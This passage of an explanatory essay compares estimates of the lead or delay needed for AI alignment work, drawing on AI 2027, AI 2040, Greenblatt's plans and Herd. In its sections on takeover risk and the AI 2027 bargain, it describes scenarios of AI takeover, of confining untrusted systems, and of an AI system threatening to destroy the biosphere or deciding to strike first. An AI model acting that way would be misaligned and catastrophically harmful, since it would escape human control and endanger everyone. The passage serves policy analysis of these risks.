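Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that alignment fails. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), he expects the first aligned systems to follow the instructions of the people who control them. They will probably not use the systems to stop others from getting their own, so systems that can improve themselves will spread to more owners. Eventually one owner may hide a system, let it grow stronger and strike first. He presents this as a worry and hopes others will refute it.

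In Herd's argument, the system that causes the disaster may be perfectly aligned with its owner. The disaster could therefore happen even if every developer were careful about alignment, because a careful developer could still sell or lose its system to someone violent. A long lead would postpone the disaster and give the leader more time to stop such systems from spreading, but would not otherwise make the world safer.

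Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher also prefer to stop dangerous development everywhere. They compared four scenarios for how governments might handle advanced AI and favoured "Off Switch and Halt". According to *We need breadth-first AI safety plans*, their report shows that this strategy depends on the fewest conditions and has several ways to succeed. It requires governments to agree, but no company has to finish alignment before its lead runs out.

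### Why AI 2040 prefers a tie

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Under the deal, the leader stops trying to stay ahead. Both countries raise a shared limit on AI ability at the same time, and AI companies share everything about their research except the model weights, as Kokotajlo told Axios. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that the deal prohibits rapid intelligence explosions driven by automated research. Followers can then catch up to the limit but cannot rush past it.

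The main reason for this choice is that a lead is too short for the safety work. Kokotajlo thinks losing control is more likely than not if the race continues, because progress would be too fast and the systems' work too complex for people to understand. The agreement would allow years of research, rather than a few months, by systems about as able as the best human experts. Guards and software would confine these systems to secure data centres, so people could use them before knowing whether they were fully trustworthy.

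China might accept the deal because it is behind. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten blog post by a contributor to the scenario, argues that an enforced tie is in China's favour. American officials fear that slowing down alone would give China a dangerous advantage, and the deal removes that fear only if neither country can cheat.

Inspectors would track new chips from the factory and trace old ones through customer records. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Under Gan's square-root rule, research with 1.5% of the chips would run at about 12% of full speed, so an 18-month takeoff would last about 12 years. If inspectors missed 6% of the chips, the takeoff would last about six years. Both estimates draw on the AI Futures Project's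 view of takeoff, so their agreement is only weak evidence for either.

Each country would effectively have a lead of more than ten years over a cheating rival, which neither could expect to get by racing. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project blog quotes the group's estimate that a covert project in the scenario has a less than 10% chance of victory, but objects that China might cheat anyway, since the agreement would slow American progress even if the secret project failed.

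The delay cannot last forever. Astral Codex Ten notes that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years, and that better chips and methods may eventually let someone train a dangerous system on equipment a university could own. Inspectors could then no longer find every project. The goal in the scenario is therefore to finish the alignment work within a decade or two.

SmarterX's *The 90-Page Plan to Delay Superintelligent AI Until 2040* lists the four alternatives that American presidential candidates face in the scenario's 2028. Plan B uses an American-led coalition against China, Plan C spends the lead on safety under strong regulation, Plan D races with light rules, and Plan S shuts down AI development worldwide. The AI Futures Project recommends Plan A but also prefers Plan C to Plan D. It published the alignment roadmap for a company following Plan C and endorsed slowing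 down over racing in its earlier scenario. Spending the lead is still a poor substitute for an agreement, given the risk of takeover that the roadmap estimates under Plan C.

### A year or two more

In September 2026, Amodei urged companies and governments to slow frontier development and called for "an extra year or two". He was asking for a delay in AI progress rather than a lead over a particular rival. If all developers slowed together, no one would need to be a year ahead, but if only American companies slowed, they would need a lead of a year or two over China to avoid falling behind. China's average lag of seven months would cover little more than half of a one-year delay.

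Amodei's company, Anthropic, has separately suggested that the United States and its allies may be able to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they stop China from evading chip export controls and distilling American models. A lead of that size could be long enough for Amodei's delay without help from China. Anthropic also expects such a lead to strengthen efforts to work with Chinese experts on safety.

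A larger lead could also make an agreement harder to reach peacefully. In *AI 2027*, China fears that the United States is building an insurmountable advantage, asks for a mutual slowdown, and considers war if it cannot get one. In *AI 2040*, the same fear leads China to negotiate. Neither scenario gives a way to calculate how large a lead would make war more likely than a deal.

### The figures compared

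The table gives each figure with its unit, its main condition and the assumption that would change it most. It omits Christiano, LeCun and Byrnes because they argued about the defenders' strength without giving a lead in months. It also omits Kokotajlo's 2019 range of about four months to three years because that was the lead needed to dominate the world, which is more than containment requires.

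| Source and date | Figure and unit | Main condition | Would change most with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research's essay on handing over to AI | About 1 month of lead left after the handoff | The first systems really are trustworthy | Alignment difficulty |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending (April 2025) | 2 months of calendar lead, then five times the rival's computing power | The government merges American projects, and alignment takes about three months | Alignment difficulty |
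| Karnofsky (2023) | Several months of calendar lead | Roughly human-level systems are not too hard to align | Alignment difficulty |
| Greenblatt, Plan D (October 2025) | Almost no time for safety work | A small team works inside an unwilling company | Willingness to act |
| Greenblatt, Plan C (October 2025) | 2–9 months for safety work | The leading company spends its own lead | Willingness to act |
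| Greenblatt, Plan B (October 2025) | 1–3 years for safety work | The US government acts | Willingness to act |
| Anthropic's forecast for 2028 | 12–24 months of lead over China | Export controls and limits on distillation work | Willingness to act |
| Amodei (September 2026) | 1–2 extra years before more powerful systems | Developers slow down together, or the leader is far enough ahead | Willingness to act |
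| Yudkowsky (2022) | About 2 years until others can build a dangerous system | The leader performs a decisive act in time | Alignment difficulty |
| *AI 2040* (July 2026) | 10 years of delay, with no lead needed | The United States and China can verify the deal | Takeoff speed |
| Greenblatt, Plan A (October 2025) | About 10 years for safety work, with a 7% takeover risk | Strong international cooperation | Willingness to act |
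| Herd (2024) | No lead is enough by itself | Nobody halts the spread of self-improving systems | Offence-defence balance |

A careful company could plausibly have the lead in the first three rows, or the lead that Plan C needs, but those rows assume that most of the alignment problem is manageable. The ten-year figures allow for much harder research and require far more political cooperation. A one-month figure and a ten-year figure can both be reasonable if the first describes a trustworthy system after the handoff and the second covers everything needed to get there.

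### Why alignment difficulty matters most to some

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about how hard it will be to align the first systems powerful enough to be useful. Karnofsky thinks modest progress might be enough, after which those systems could do much of the remaining work. If he came to believe that the first attempt would require decades of new science, he would have almost no reason to value a lead of several months. Conversely, Yudkowsky's textbook example implies that two years would be plenty if researchers already had reliable methods.

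Alignment difficulty also explains the low estimate of one month in Redwood Research's essay. That estimate applies after people have made the first trustworthy systems. If safety work stayed very hard after that, the estimate could rise to the 30 months calculated earlier.

Greenblatt's 75% risk estimate for Plan E would fall if alignment turned out to be easy, because even careless companies might succeed. His 7% estimate for Plan A would rise if no method could align a superintelligence within ten years, unless the world extended the pause. The two estimates suggest he considers alignment too hard for companies that barely try, but possible with time and effort.

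### Whether an aligned majority can win

Herd's conclusion depends most on offence being stronger than defence. If LeCun is right that larger numbers of good systems can stop a rogue one, an owner who strikes first will usually fail. If Christiano's strategy-stealing argument holds, the people who start with most of the world's influence will also keep most of it. But if Byrnes is right that defenders often cannot use their full strength, a world with many aligned systems could still end in disaster. The large aligned majority Karnofsky hopes for would then be much less useful.

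The bargain in *AI 2027* is also sensitive to this. By February 2028 in the story, OpenBrain's system can design an organism that would probably destroy the biosphere, and DeepCent's system is only slightly behind. A weaker system that could credibly make such a threat would have little reason to accept a small share. It might demand as much as its stronger rival, or OpenBrain's system might decide that it had to strike first. OpenBrain's extra computing power would then give it much less advantage in the negotiations.

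### What a slower takeoff would change

The AI Futures Project's preference for an agreement depends heavily on takeoff speed. Astral Codex Ten's author fears that the world could go from basically normal to completely under a superintelligence's control within a year or two, which is too fast for governments to respond. He concedes that he is wrong about everything if AI is on track only for a few impressive innovations in the 2040s. In that case, the ten-year delay would sacrifice a great deal to solve a problem that people could have handled as it developed.

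Slower takeoff would also help Karnofsky's careful company, because it could do more research before the most dangerous systems arrived. It would change Yudkowsky's two-year deadline less than one might expect, because by the formula above, slower growth in effective computing power delays weaker developers without stopping them. He would need a better way to align the leader's system, or a way to keep everyone else from building one, before he could treat the extra time as a solution.

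### What people would agree to do

Greenblatt's plans differ most in how willing people are to act. The same leading company might have two to nine months if it used its lead for safety, and almost none if its executives insisted on racing. *What's the short timeline plan?* asks what safety researchers should tell a company that expects to build human-level AI by 2027 but refuses to delay by more than three months. Under that policy, a company with a nine-month lead could use only three months of it.

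*AI 2027* makes the same point through a committee's 6–4 vote to slow OpenBrain down. If two members had changed their minds, OpenBrain would have raced ahead with the same lead, rival and evidence. *AI 2027* predicts that people will face a choice like this while the evidence is still disputed. Better measurements of alignment would therefore help partly by making the danger harder for reluctant people to dismiss.

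The plans that take the most time are also the hardest politically. According to Timewell (2026), a company column, *AI 2040* calls its Plan A "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction" and does not present it as a best guess at what will happen. Paul Roetzer, SmarterX's founder, said that Plan A "sounds great" but did not seem viable. A reader objected that the scenario never considers that the American government might take over the AI companies. In *AI 2027*, a limited version of that takeover provides the chips that win back the lead, so even an estimate of two months depends on how far a government is prepared to go.
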